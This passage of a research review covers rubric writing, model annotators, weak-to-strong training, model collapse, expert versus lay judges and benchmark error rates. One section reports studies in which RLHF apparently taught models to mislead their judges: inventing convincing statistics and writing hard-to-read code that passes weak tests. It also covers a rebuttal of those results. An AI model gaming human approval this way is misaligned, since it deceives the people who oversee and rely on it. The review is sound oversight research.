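where z_i is positive if criterion i favours a and negative if it favours b, w_i is the criterion's general importance, and α_i(x) is its relevance to this question. Training adjusts α and w until F favours the answers that people preferred. The researchers then looked for new criteria in the pairs that the method still got wrong or only narrowly right.

With six criteria from this bank, the judge got 82.8% right, compared with 59.0% using its own rubrics and 83.1% using human ones. But on safety questions, it got 83.8% right with the bank's criteria and 92.5% with the human rubrics.

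The method still needed people to compare answers, though not to write a rubric. It learned from about 36,600 preference examples in HelpSteer3, a dataset of human preferences that also supplied some of the benchmark's pairs. Sun and colleagues removed overlapping text, but the two sets may still reflect the tastes of similar people.

Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues (2026), in *Rubricon*, did without human preferences as well. They assume that a strong model usually gives better answers than a much weaker one. For each criterion in a draft rubric, they calculate

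e = (pass rate of the strong model's answers) − (pass rate of the weak model's answers)

They keep the draft with the highest average e. A model then writes deliberately bad answers that the rubric might miss, and adds criteria to catch them. Finally, they delete criteria whose e is below −0.1.

To test the rubrics, they used them to rank answers from eight models and compared the ranking with one based on expert-written rubrics. The average correlation was 0.43, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The best rival method reached 0.39. A correlation of 0.43 is hard to judge without knowing how closely two experts' rubrics would agree. The correlation was highest, at 0.52, in finance and law, where the model writing the rubric also saw an expert's step-by-step reasoning.

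This rule could also delete useful criteria. If the strong model often states doubtful facts with confidence while the weak one hedges, a criterion that penalises false confidence would have a negative e, and the method would delete it. The method is therefore least reliable for faults that appear as models get better, which include many plausible wrong answers.

Training on these rubrics improved a small model, but the experiment didn't compare this with training on expert-written ones. Tkachenko and colleagues still recommend that experts review every generated rubric, which they say takes far less time than writing one from scratch. They work for Handshake AI, a company that supplies expert data.

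*RubricRAG* (2026) found that the rubrics models wrote without help were sensible but generic. Showing a model human-written rubrics for similar questions brought its rubrics closer to the human standard, though they still fell short. Like the general principles in *ClinAlign*, a human-written rubric can help with many later questions.

### Models in place of expert annotators

Tseng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Models as Expert Annotators*, had six models label 200 items from each of five datasets in finance, law and biomedicine that experts had already labelled using written guidelines. The four models without extended reasoning matched the experts' labels 64% to 69% of the time on average. The best of them scored 86.5% on one legal task but only 47% on another.

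Asking these models to reason step by step lowered their average scores, and the two reasoning models were seldom significantly better. Accuracy rose when three models discussed their labels, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet rarely changed its answer, even when it was wrong.

These models date from 2024 and early 2025, so current ones may do better. The experts also set the labels by consensus, and one expert working alone wouldn't always match them either. So the scores don't measure how far the models were from a typical expert.

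### A few hours of expert time

Developers can also have models do most of the labelling and ask experts only about the hard cases. *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (He, Zhou and colleagues, September 2026) tested this on transcripts of mathematics tutoring. Two education experts had spent six months developing a codebook, a set of written rules for labelling data. It defined 29 things a tutor might be doing in an utterance.

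The researchers went back to the first version of the codebook and had six models from different companies use it to label 6,595 utterances. They measured the models' disagreement on each one by

D = −Σ p_c · log₂ p_c / log₂ 6

where p_c is the share of models that chose label c. If all six agree, D is 0, and if all six differ, it is 1. An even split between two labels gives 0.39.

Each expert then labelled 60 disputed utterances and explained her reasons, without seeing the models' answers. GPT-5.6 Sol used these labels and reasons to rewrite the codebook. The researchers also tried having experts edit the model's proposed changes, or answer its questions about unclear rules. To compare the codebooks, they had the six models label 4,032 other utterances and checked the results against the experts' agreed labels:

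| Codebook | Accuracy | Time per expert |
|---|---|---|
| First version | 53.4% | – |
| Revised by a model alone | 53.1% | none |
| Model's revisions, edited by experts | 52.0–53.7% | 0.9 hours |
| Revised using experts' answers to questions | 55.2–60.5% | 3.0 hours |
| Revised using experts' labels and reasons | 64.9% | 2.8 hours |
| Developed by experts over six months | 57.8% | about 300 hours on the whole project |

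The model did not improve accuracy on its own, and having experts edit its proposals hardly helped. The best results came when experts decided the difficult cases and the model turned their decisions into rules.

The experts had already finished the six-month project, so they brought everything they had learned from it to the three hours of work. The result therefore doesn't show that three hours can replace six months. GPT-5.6 Sol also did not rewrite the experts' final codebook, so some of its advantage may come from writing rules that are easier for other models to follow. The study covers only one project with two experts.

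Choosing cases by disagreement also misses any mistake that all the models share, because D is 0 and no expert sees the case. Shared mistakes may be common, because even on the ten labels with the least disagreement, the models' F1 score with the first codebook was only 0.66 out of 1.

### A strong model with a weaker teacher

If a model becomes better than its judges, their labels will contain mistakes that it might have avoided. OpenAI researchers studied this problem in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023). They trained a weak model on correct labels, had it label new examples, and trained a much stronger model on the results, mistakes included. They also trained the strong model on correct labels to find out how well it could do. Their measure was the performance gap recovered:

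PGR = (student's score − weak model's score) / (strong model's score with correct labels − weak model's score)

If the weak model scores 60%, the student 75%, and the strong model trained on correct labels 90%, the PGR is 0.5. A student that only matches the weak model has a PGR of 0.

When GPT-4 was the student and the teacher was at about the level of GPT-2, the PGR on language tasks reached nearly 0.8. The researchers achieved this by changing the loss so that the student could keep its own confident answers when the teacher disagreed. The method probably works because pre-training has already taught the student much of the task, so even imperfect labels are enough to indicate which skill to use.

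The method did much worse at training reward models on comparisons of ChatGPT answers, where the student recovered only about a tenth of the gap with ordinary training. This is discouraging for AI feedback, because an AI judge also has to choose the better of two answers.

Burns and colleagues point out two ways in which their experiment may be easier than the real problem. Future models may imitate human mistakes more easily than GPT-4 imitated a small model's, because their training text is full of human mistakes. GPT-4's training text also included plenty of human writing about the test tasks, but nobody has written examples of superhuman work.

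Later research helps explain when a student can surpass its teacher. Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proved for a simplified setting with squared errors that

student's error ≤ teacher's error − disagreement between student and teacher

The student therefore improves on its teacher by at least the amount that the two still disagree after training. The proof assumes, among other things, that the student can represent the correct answer. If the teacher's mistakes are regular enough for the student to copy exactly, the disagreement is 0 and the theorem does not guarantee any improvement. This fits the earlier finding that systematic errors in a judge do more harm than random ones.

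Another possibility is to ask experts only questions they can answer reliably. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2024) found that models fine-tuned on easy questions often did almost as well on hard questions as models fine-tuned on hard ones. It also notes that labels for hard questions cost more and contain more errors.

### Synthetic data and distillation

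Models can produce training examples as well as judge them. In distillation, a stronger model (the teacher) writes synthetic data for a weaker one (the student) to imitate. Lù and Reddy (2026), in *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization*, used this to teach a small model to carry out tasks on websites. People who make such data by hand usually divide the work into three roles, and the researchers gave all of them to Google's Gemini 3 Pro:

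1. As task designer, it explored a website in the role of an invented user, then wrote a task and a hint about what success would look like.
2. As annotator, it attempted the task without seeing the hint.
3. As supervisor, it used the hint to judge whether the attempt had succeeded.

For 2,322 of the 3,000 tasks, an attempt passed. After training on the passing attempts, a model with 9 billion weights solved 41.5% of the human-written tasks in the WebArena benchmark, up from 31.0%. Gemini, the teacher model, solved 51.2%, so training closed about half the gap. A weaker teacher, Gemini 3 Flash, supplied more training examples but produced a much worse student.

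Gemini graded 69% to 85% of its own attempts as successful, depending on the website, which is well above its score on the human-written tasks. The tasks it wrote may have been easier, or its grading may have been too lenient.

This experiment used no expert demonstrations, so distillation can replace some human work. But it mostly transfers abilities the teacher model already has. It can help a small model catch up, but improving the best model requires data that is better than that model's usual output.

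### When models train on their own output

Quality can fall with every generation if each new model trains on the previous one's output. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) call this model collapse in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. They fine-tuned a small language model on Wikipedia text, had it generate a replacement dataset, trained the next model on that, and repeated the process. By the ninth generation, the model produced a list of jackrabbits of different colours when given a prompt about medieval architecture.

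When models train on text written by earlier models, rare material disappears first. In a hypothetical example, one document in 1,000 describes a rare disease, and each model trains on 1,000 documents written by the previous one and reproduces the proportions it finds there. The first generated set has a 37% chance of omitting the disease, in which case no later model can learn about it. The chance that the disease has disappeared rises to about 73% after five rounds and 84% after ten. A lot of professional knowledge is rare on the web, so it is especially at risk.

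Keeping the original data prevents most of this damage, because every new model then sees the rare document again. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues compared replacing the old data in each round with adding to it. In a simple linear model, replacement multiplies the original error by n after n rounds. If the data accumulate, the error never exceeds

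1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + … = π²/6 ≈ 1.64

times the original, however many rounds there are. Each new set is a smaller share of the total, so its errors matter less and less. The researchers also avoided collapse in small language models by letting the data accumulate.

Verification also helps, by removing wrong outputs before the next model learns from them. In *Beyond Model Collapse* (2024), Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues showed that even an imperfect verifier can prevent collapse. But selecting among a model's outputs can't restore what the model no longer produces, such as mentions of the rare disease, so developers still need original data.

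Developers can do both, and they have no reason to throw away the human text they already have. Model collapse is therefore a good reason to handle synthetic data carefully, but a weak argument that such data can't improve models.

### Beyond the best human data

In a September 2026 essay on data bottlenecks, Forethought considers how far AI-made data could go and whether a shortage of data would stop an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems take over AI research and rapidly improve themselves. Forethought argues that developers now improve their data mostly by drawing on what people can already do. They filter out poor text, pay experts for demonstrations and build RL tasks from software that people have written.

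These methods can raise the quality of data only to about the level of the best humans, which Forethought calls the human-quality ceiling. AI systems have to create better data themselves to go beyond it. For example, a model could think for a long time about a problem and produce a better solution than usual, and its successor could learn to give such solutions directly. This takes a lot of compute, and Forethought expects progress to slow when models reach the ceiling.

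It argues that the slowdown is unlikely to prevent acceleration, because the extra difficulty applies about equally to every later step. In its example, AI would take four months to go from human level to somewhat superhuman and one more month to reach superintelligence. The extra difficulty might make each step take 50% longer, or six months and one and a half months, but the second step would still be four times as fast as the first.

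Forethought expects a second delay because there would be no existing training material about newly invented techniques. Models learned about the Transformer from millions of blog posts, tutorials and programs. AI systems could write similar material about their own inventions, but that would take resources. Forethought would be surprised if the two delays together more than doubled the length of the explosion. But it thinks data shortages could significantly delay the point at which AI can automate AI research in the first place.

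The example assumes that the extra difficulty stays roughly constant. If it made the first step 1.5 times as long and the second six times as long, each would take six months, and progress wouldn't accelerate. That could happen if better work also became harder to check. There is some evidence that the ceiling matters less than it would in that case. Forethought notes that data in many areas is already close to the human level, and if software progress there hasn't slowed, the ceiling's effect is probably small.

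One reader of the essay doubts that an accelerating explosion could begin before AI learns from examples about as efficiently as people do. The reader argues that good research judgment has to keep up with a changing field, which requires learning from few examples.

#### Setting and checking tasks

Forethought argues that data could rise above the human level because hard tasks are easier to set and check than to solve. Wei's sudoku example illustrates easy checking, and some tasks are also easy to set. A computer can multiply two 300-digit prime numbers almost instantly, but nobody knows a practical way for today's computers to recover them from the product. Checking an answer takes one multiplication. Putting a bug into a working program is often easier than finding it, and a mathematician can state a conjecture in Lean without knowing how to prove it. Experts can therefore build tasks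 whose solutions are better than anything they could demonstrate.

The premise looks weaker for work that depends on judgment. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, most models judged answers well with human criteria but only slightly better than chance with criteria they had written themselves. Similarly, He and colleagues found that a model couldn't improve the accuracy of a codebook without expert decisions on disputed cases. These results suggest that a model that can apply a standard may still be unable to write one. However, both tests measured agreement with human standards, so they can't show whether a model could develop better standards of its own.

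A task also has to teach something useful. A developer could generate any number of factoring problems, but solving them wouldn't teach a model which experiment to run next. AI research is a relatively good case for the premise, because an AI company can run the experiment and measure whether the resulting model improves.

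## Whether only experts can tell a correct answer from a convincing wrong one

In most other work, somebody has to read a model's answer and decide whether it is right. To test whether only experts can do this, researchers could show the same answers to experts and non-experts and count how many wrong ones each group accepts. Few studies do exactly that, and many treat the experts' verdict as the truth and measure how closely other judges agree with it. Such studies can show that expertise changes the verdict, but not that the experts are right.

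### Machine translation

Some of the most direct comparisons come from translation. In 2018, Microsoft claimed that its system translated Chinese news into English as well as people did. Its evidence came from bilingual crowd workers, who scored single sentences from 0 to 100.

Toral, Castilho and colleagues (2018), in *Attaining the Unattainable?*, repeated the comparison with two professional translators and three bilingual researchers who had no translation qualifications. For each sentence, the judges saw the neighbouring sentences and ranked a human translation, Microsoft's output and Google's. In scores calculated from these rankings, the professionals put the human translation 1.05 points ahead of Microsoft's for texts originally written in Chinese. The non-experts put it only 0.38 points ahead, a lead that was not statistically significant.

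The professionals also agreed with each other more. The usual measure of agreement is

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

so 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. It was 0.25 for the professionals and 0.13 for the non-experts. Both figures are low, and two professionals are too few to represent the whole profession.

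Even professionals can miss errors when they see too little of the text. In *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?* (2018), Läubli, Sennrich and Volk asked professional translators which of two translations better expressed the meaning of the Chinese. On isolated sentences, they chose the human version 86 times and the machine version 103 times, not a significant difference. On whole articles, they chose the human version 104 times and the machine version 74 times. In one article, the machine had translated the name of an app in three different ways, which a judge can't notice from a single sentence. The experiment had no crowd workers to compare with the professionals, so it shows the value of context rather than expertise. Still, a developer who shows experts only fragments may gain little from paying for their expertise.

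Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021), in *Experts, Errors, and Context*, ran a much larger comparison, using translations from a 2020 competition. Professional translators marked every error they found, up to five per segment. A major error such as a mistranslation usually cost 5 points and a minor one 1 point, so a sentence with one of each scored 6. A separate group of professionals rated the same translations on a scale from 0 to 6, as did crowd workers. The table gives the ranks of five of the ten Chinese-to-English translations:

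| Translation | Crowd workers, 0–6 scale | Professionals, 0–6 scale | Professionals, marking errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human A | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Human B | 7 | 2 | 2 |
| VolcTrans (machine) | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| THUNLP (machine) | 1 | 7 | 7 |
| Online-B (machine) | 10 | 10 | 10 |

Both groups of professionals ranked the two human translations first, even though the groups used different methods. The crowd workers preferred a machine system that the professionals ranked seventh, but agreed with them about which system was worst. Some of the difference may be noise, because each sentence got three professional ratings and only one crowd rating.

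Human B came last of nine in the competition's own crowd ratings. However, those raters compared each translation with another human translation instead of the Chinese original, a method that can penalise a good translation for using different words.

Crowd workers did better on translations from English into German, where they ranked two human translations first and second, as the professionals did. But they ranked a third human translation, which linguists had deliberately paraphrased, below two machine systems, while the professionals ranked it above every machine system. Freitag and colleagues think crowd workers prefer literal translations that are easy to rate. A model trained on crowd workers' preferences would probably learn to translate more literally.

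Almost all the automatic scoring programs they examined agreed with the professionals more closely than the competition's human raters did. A developer could therefore have improved on those raters without asking a professional to judge every translation. But when the researchers added human translations to the list for German, the programs' average correlation with the professionals' ranking fell from 0.64 to 0.12. The programs could rank machine systems, but they often failed to recognise translations better than any machine's. A developer who wants to surpass the best existing model needs a judge who can recognise such translations.

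These results support the premise that fewer people can judge models as the models improve. *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human-Machine Parity in Language Translation* (2020) points out that the studies that supported using crowd workers tested older, weaker systems. Those studies also mostly compared crowd workers with developers of translation software, who aren't usually professional translators.

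Even experts find newer translation systems hard to judge. *Benchmarking GPT-4 against Human Translators* (2024) found that experts didn't reach high agreement on whether GPT-4's translation or a person's was better, though they tended to score the person's higher. In English-to-Russian translation, *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026) found that the best systems now make fewer accuracy errors than human translators but are less fluent.

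Readers can also notice things that automatic scores miss. *AI translation of literary texts is "fine"* (2026) compared human and machine translations of the openings of 15 recent novels. Readers couldn't reliably tell them apart, but they preferred the human versions when they read closely, even though the machine versions got higher automatic scores. Readers often preferred whichever version they believed was human, so prejudice against machines may explain part of the result.

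### Questions that a web search doesn't answer

GPQA, a benchmark of 448 four-option multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, tests whether searching the web can replace expertise. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), specialists wrote the questions to be hard to answer with a search engine. Skilled people from outside the field, given unrestricted web access, spent more than 30 minutes per question on average and got 34% right. Experts who had or were working towards a doctorate in the field got 65%, or 74% after a correction for mistakes they later identified.

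Someone who guesses every answer will get 25%, so the gap in knowledge between experts and non-experts is wider than the gap in their scores. If people know the answer to a share k of the questions and guess the rest, their score is k + (1 − k)/4, which gives a k of 12% for the non-experts and 53% for the experts.

The specialists designed these questions to defeat non-experts, so GPQA shows that such questions exist but not how common they are in ordinary work. Its hardest subset, GPQA Diamond, contains only the 198 questions that both expert annotators answered correctly and most non-experts got wrong, so the selection itself guarantees a gap between the two groups. Choosing an answer also differs slightly from judging a model's answer, which may come with an explanation that helps or misleads the judge.

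GPT-4 scored 39% on GPQA Diamond when the benchmark came out. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which is no longer among the leading models, scored 75.8% in 2025. The experts' 65% is for the full set, so we can't compare it directly with these scores. But although people needed expertise to write the questions, a model that answers three-quarters of the Diamond set correctly could judge answers to it, probably much better than a skilled outsider with a search engine.

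### When human approval becomes the reward

RL can make a judge's job harder, because it rewards the model for whatever the judge accepts. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether training a model on human approval makes its wrong answers more convincing. They used two tasks:

- **Reading.** A model with 7 billion weights chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The 35 judges, mostly teachers, writers, editors or college students, had the passage in front of them and three minutes to decide which answer was right.
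- **Programming.** Another small model wrote a program to solve a problem. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes to decide whether it was correct, and they could run it and write their own tests.

For reading, Wen and colleagues tried two reward models. One had learned from people's verdicts on the same kind of task, and the other from general preferences on Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare models' answers. In programming, the reward was for passing the two simplest tests, because students in a pilot study had mostly relied on simple tests. The researchers then compared how often judges accepted wrong outputs before and after RL:

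| Task and reward | Change in overall approval | Wrong outputs accepted before RL | Wrong outputs accepted after RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, simple tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models' actual correctness hardly improved in any of the three cases. After the models were trained with the task-specific reward, judges reached the wrong verdict 58.5% of the time, which is worse than random guessing.

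The reading model had learned to argue more consistently and to make up more convincing evidence, such as statistics. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read, so the students relied more on their own tests, which its faulty programs often passed. In one case, the students' tests found no fault in a program that passed only 26.8% of the full set of tests. Before RL, the model's program had passed 58.3% but usually failed the first test a student wrote.

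The study didn't compare judges with different levels of skill, so it doesn't show that experts would have done better. For the reading questions, the correct answers came from groups of three to five people who had no time limit. More time may therefore help as much as expertise when the text contains everything the judge needs.

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later reviewed the original study's code and found major bugs that made the training unrealistic and very easy to exploit. When they fixed the bugs in one of the three settings, they found no evidence for the original claims. They acknowledge in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF* that their evidence isn't comprehensive. The judges in the original study did accept more wrong answers after the model was trained, but the bugs may be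 responsible, so the results are poor evidence about what ordinary RL on human approval does.

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports a separate experiment with results consistent with the original study. Training on human feedback increased the share of answers with a perfect satisfaction rating to over 80%. In a test about shopping advice, it also made the model use more empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and true but misleading statements. Training can therefore increase approval while making answers less honest, though the experiment didn't measure how many false answers people would accept.

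### Medicine and law

Studies have reached different conclusions about how well lay people judge medical advice. Participants in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024) couldn't tell AI answers from doctors' answers, and rated even the less accurate AI answers about as valid and trustworthy as the doctors'. In *But it sounded confident*, however, participants generally trusted accurate advice from a chatbot and often, though not always, recognised inaccurate advice. Accuracy affected their trust more than a confident tone or a disclaimer did. Perhaps the errors in the second study were easier to notice.

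In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), ten lay people and five physicians rated answers to the same questions. Lay people found ChatGPT's answers harder to understand when physicians considered them more accurate and complete. Rewarding clarity alone might therefore make this model less accurate. With Gemini, lay people tended to trust the answers that physicians considered more accurate. The sample is too small to tell how general either pattern is.

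Model judges can come close to physicians on some tasks. *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (2026) used DeepSeek-V4-Pro to mark open-ended exam answers against reference answers, and its agreement with medical experts was κ = 0.65. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026), physicians agreed with one another at about κ = 0.61. The two studies used different questions, so this is only a rough comparison. The model in the Polish study also relied on reference answers that somebody had to supply.

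A model judge that works in one setting can fail in another. *HealMed* (2026) compared a model's scores for medical answers with experts' scores in three languages. On a measure where 1 is perfect agreement, the result was 0.77 in Thai, 0.56 in Chinese and 0.11 in Japanese. These figures are imprecise because there were only 15 questions per language, but a developer who had checked the judge only in Thai would have trusted it too much.

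*AI Consilium* (2026) reviews several other comparisons. Model judges agreed well with people on summaries of clinical text, but on real patient cases, model judges' ratings differed substantially from those of more than 400 physicians. In another study, the best of five models reproduced clinicians' ratings on only some of eleven criteria. Combining the models into a jury helped only a little, which is what we'd expect if the models make some of the same mistakes.

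The evidence from law is thinner and only weakly supports the case for expert judges. In *Objection Overruled!* (2024), lay people who didn't know the source were more willing to act on a language model's advice than on a lawyer's. Lawyers often hedge and present both sides, which may make their advice less attractive even when the caution is justified. But willingness to act on advice doesn't measure whether people can spot a legal error.

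Models do not reliably replace legal experts either, as the uneven results on legal tasks in the annotation tests by Tseng and colleagues showed.

### Mathematical proofs

More training doesn't always change a person's judgment much. *When LLMs Help -- and Hurt -- Teaching Assistants in Proof-Based Courses* (2026) compared graduate and undergraduate teaching assistants who graded the same students' proofs. They gave the same grade for the quality of the solution 87% of the time. When they disagreed, one of them had often missed an error.

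A model agreed with the graduates 67% of the time and with the undergraduates 63%. It often found the real mistakes but graded them more harshly, and it penalised students for omitting steps the course allowed them to skip. Some of the disagreement therefore came from the course's standards rather than the mathematics. The undergraduates knew the material, so the result doesn't extend to lay people, who may not be able to follow a proof.

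Model judges have more trouble with advanced proofs. In *GTBench* (2026), which covers graph theory, two experts agreed with each other at κ = 0.52 to 0.57 and with the model judge at 0.48 to 0.64. On one topic, though, the experts mostly found made-up claims, while the judge marked the same proofs as using the wrong method. The researchers take this as a sign that the judge has trouble detecting subtle definition errors in long proofs.

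*Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) tested an automatic grader on proofs for olympiad-style problems. The grader's average scores for 14 models correlated with those of human experts at 0.96 on easier problems and 0.93 on harder ones. For 170 models, the correlation was 0.87. But errors on individual proofs can cancel out in an average, while RL uses the score of each attempt. The researchers recommend using the grader alongside human verification when individual grades must be accurate.

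How developers organise model judges also affects their accuracy. In *Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models* (2025), a single general judge agreed poorly with human labels. Five specialised judges, one for the final answer and four for different kinds of mistake in the steps, together reached an F1 score of 0.93 out of 1. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) found that the best cheap, openly available judges did as well as frontier models on pass/fail verdicts, at 1–10% of the cost. Requiring every judge to pass a proof let fewer wrong proofs through, while a majority vote accepted more of the correct ones. Since accepting plausible wrong answers does the most harm in training, a unanimous vote may be the better choice.

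### Judges who get a model's criticism

A person who couldn't find an error alone may still recognise it when somebody points it out. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, tested this at OpenAI with CriticGPT. Contractors hid bugs in the code in its training data, so they could judge whether a critique had found a bug that they might never have found themselves. This way, people can train a critic that is better than they are at finding errors.

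The contractors reported a median of five years' experience with Python and took about 50 minutes to review each piece of code. CriticGPT still caught many more of the inserted bugs than they did. On errors that ChatGPT had made naturally, contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 63% of the time. McAleese and colleagues attribute the gap mostly to the contractors' shorter reviews, then to missing knowledge, for instance of particular software libraries, and then to the difficulty of the bugs. They think some people could surely beat the model, so the result doesn't show that CriticGPT was better than the best experts.

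CriticGPT also reported nonexistent and trivial bugs much more often than people did. When contractors edited its critiques, they covered more of the serious problems than they had alone and made fewer false claims than CriticGPT did, but they found no more of the problems than CriticGPT found by itself. The contractors mainly helped by removing false alarms, which still takes someone who can read the code and see that the supposed bug isn't there.

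The researchers also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training data that a first annotator had rated "flawless", most of it not code. When CriticGPT flagged a problem, they asked a person to review the answer with the critique. In 24% of these cases, the reviewer thought the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. In a separate check without critiques, a second annotator rated the "flawless" answers this poorly only 6% of the time. The comparison favours CriticGPT because it chose the answers for review only in the first case. Persuasive but mistaken critiques could also have led some reviewers to mark down good answers. Even so, the first annotator had missed many errors.

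McAleese and colleagues did not test whether feedback from assisted contractors leads to a better model. They warn that critics may remove some human biases but introduce others, and that the new biases could do more harm if they are consistent. The programs were also short, whereas a bug in a large project may span many files.

Similar help seems to work for proofs. The judges in *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025) received a summary of possible problems from OpenAI's o4-mini and said it made them much faster and better at finding errors. Their rate of agreement with the model's verdicts did not change significantly, which suggests they weren't simply copying it. However, they were qualified mathematical judges, and they reported the improvement themselves; it was not measured.

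### Judges who hear a debate

Another way to help a judge is to have two models argue for different answers. For example, the question might be whether a tenant can end a lease early. One model quotes a clause that seems to allow it, and the other quotes a later clause that removes this right for the first year. The judge can compare the two clauses instead of reading the whole lease.

According to McAleese and colleagues, earlier studies found that debate can help people assess answers to reading questions. Judges also tended to be more accurate when the debating models were more persuasive. One of these studies used the same set of reading questions as Wen and colleagues. The judges in Wen and colleagues' experiment heard only one side, and they accepted more wrong answers after training made the model more convincing. Adding an opponent may therefore make a model's persuasiveness help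 judges rather than mislead them, though the two experiments also differed in other ways.

Most of this research uses multiple-choice questions about short science fiction stories that the judges haven't read. A quotation can give these judges the part of the story they need. Quoting a blood test result won't help much when the judge is a patient who doesn't know how to interpret it. The debaters could explain what it means, but the patient would then have to decide which explanation to believe. A debate also can't expose an error that both debaters make.

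### Where expertise changes the verdict

Expertise changes the verdict most when the judge needs background knowledge that isn't in the answer and can't be found quickly by searching. GPQA is the clearest example, and telling a good translation from an excellent one is probably another. Judging advice on a real patient's case may also belong here, but the medical studies mostly show that judges disagree, without establishing who is right. For such work, giving lay judges more time would not be enough, but a model with the relevant knowledge might be, since models now answer many GPQA questions correctly.

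Help from a model can narrow the gap between experts and non-experts when an error is hard to find but easy to confirm, such as a bug in a short program, a missing step in a proof or a contradiction between two parts of a long document. The judge still needs to know enough to reject a false alarm. For code, an ordinary programmer may be able to do this without being a specialist in the library the program uses.

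In some cases expertise hardly changes the result. Undergraduates graded course proofs much as graduates did, and crowd workers identified the worst Chinese-to-English translation system as well as professionals did.

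## How often expert-made answers and tests are wrong

Experts also make mistakes when they write the answers and tests that models learn from. AI companies keep most of their training data secret, so the best evidence on how often comes from public benchmarks, which outsiders can check. In several of the hardest ones, auditors have disputed or corrected 15% to 42% of the items.

### What benchmarks can tell us about training data

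A benchmark question and an RL task have the same basic parts, a prompt and a way to score the answer. Barber and Denain compare a common kind of RL task to the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark. Some companies make both. Scale AI, for example, supplies training data and helped create Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of very hard academic questions.

Makers of hard benchmarks often keep only the questions that models get wrong, which raises the share of questions with wrong answer keys. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti et al., 2025) reports over 70,000 attempts to stump leading models, which produced about 13,000 questions for human review. Suppose each attempt was a separate question and 2% had a wrong answer key. Models would rarely match a wrong key, so nearly all of these 1,400 questions would reach human review, where they would make up about 11% of the 13,000.

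Developers also prefer RL tasks that a model seldom solves, which has a similar effect. However, they usually want the model to succeed occasionally, which rules out questions whose answer key no attempt matches. Commercial buyers may check tasks more carefully than benchmark makers do, or less carefully because no outsider will see them. So the audits are good evidence that reliable hard questions are difficult to make, but we can't assume that commercial training data has the same error rates.

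### Humanity's Last Exam

HLE has 2,500 questions from nearly 1,000 contributors, mostly professors, researchers and people with graduate degrees. They competed for $500,000 in prizes, and anyone with an accepted question could become a co-author of the paper. Reviewers with graduate degrees looked at the questions, but the organisers didn't expect them to verify a solution if doing so would take more than five minutes.

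The research organisation FutureHouse later used people and AI to check the biology and chemistry answers against published literature. It judged about 29% of them incorrect or misleading, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*.

The organisers ran their own check on questions in biology, chemistry and health. Several experts reviewed each question, and its author could reply to their objections. The disagreement rate was about 18%, or 25% if a single objection counted as disagreement. Phan and colleagues say that one reviewer sometimes knew a crucial fact that the others had missed, such as a result in a decades-old paper, so some objections were mistaken. But authors also had a reason to defend their questions, and their replies may have kept some bad ones from being counted. The true error rate could be above or below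 18%.

The organisers had experts audit 300 questions, removed or revised others with similar problems, and then audited another 300. They estimated a final disagreement rate of 15.4% for the benchmark as a whole.

*The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reports a similar rate in physics, where 16 of 99 closely reviewed questions had an incorrect or physically impossible answer. The researchers also excluded questions with more than one defensible answer. One question about metal fatigue required a maximum number of load cycles. The answer key used 10 million, but 1 million is equally standard, and a grader would mark a model wrong for choosing it.

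In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked all 2,500 HLE questions. Outside experts assessed each question, answer and worked solution, several models tried to solve the question, and experts on the team at Alibaba made the final decision. They accepted 668 questions unchanged, revised 1,143 and marked 689 as uncertain.

Some revisions corrected only the worked solution or the formatting, so it doesn't follow that nearly three-quarters of the answers were wrong. Among the mathematics questions that failed the first check, 37% had a wrong answer and 60% had a correct one. For most of the failed questions in physics, engineering and the humanities, the reviewers couldn't determine whether the answer was correct.

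One corrected question concerns speculative decoding, in which a draft model proposes tokens and a second model accepts or rejects them. It asks what share of the proposals the second model will accept if the two models are identical. The acceptance probability for a token is

min(1, p/q)

where p is the probability that the second model gives the token and q is the probability that the draft model gives it. If the models are identical, p equals q and the answer is exactly 1. The original answer was "less than 1", because computer chips can produce slightly different numbers when they run the same model in different ways. The author had applied a true fact about hardware to a question about the algorithm. A reviewer with five minutes could easily accept this, and some engineers might still defend it as a description of real machines.

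Models scored much higher after the corrections. The table gives the percentage of text-only questions they answered correctly. The last two columns cover only questions where the researchers changed the question or the answer:

| Model | All, original | All, corrected | Changed, original | Changed, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40 | 48 | 19 | 49 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39 | 47 | 20 | 50 |
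| GPT-5.2 | 33 | 43 | 14 | 52 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 25 | 36 | 8 | 47 |

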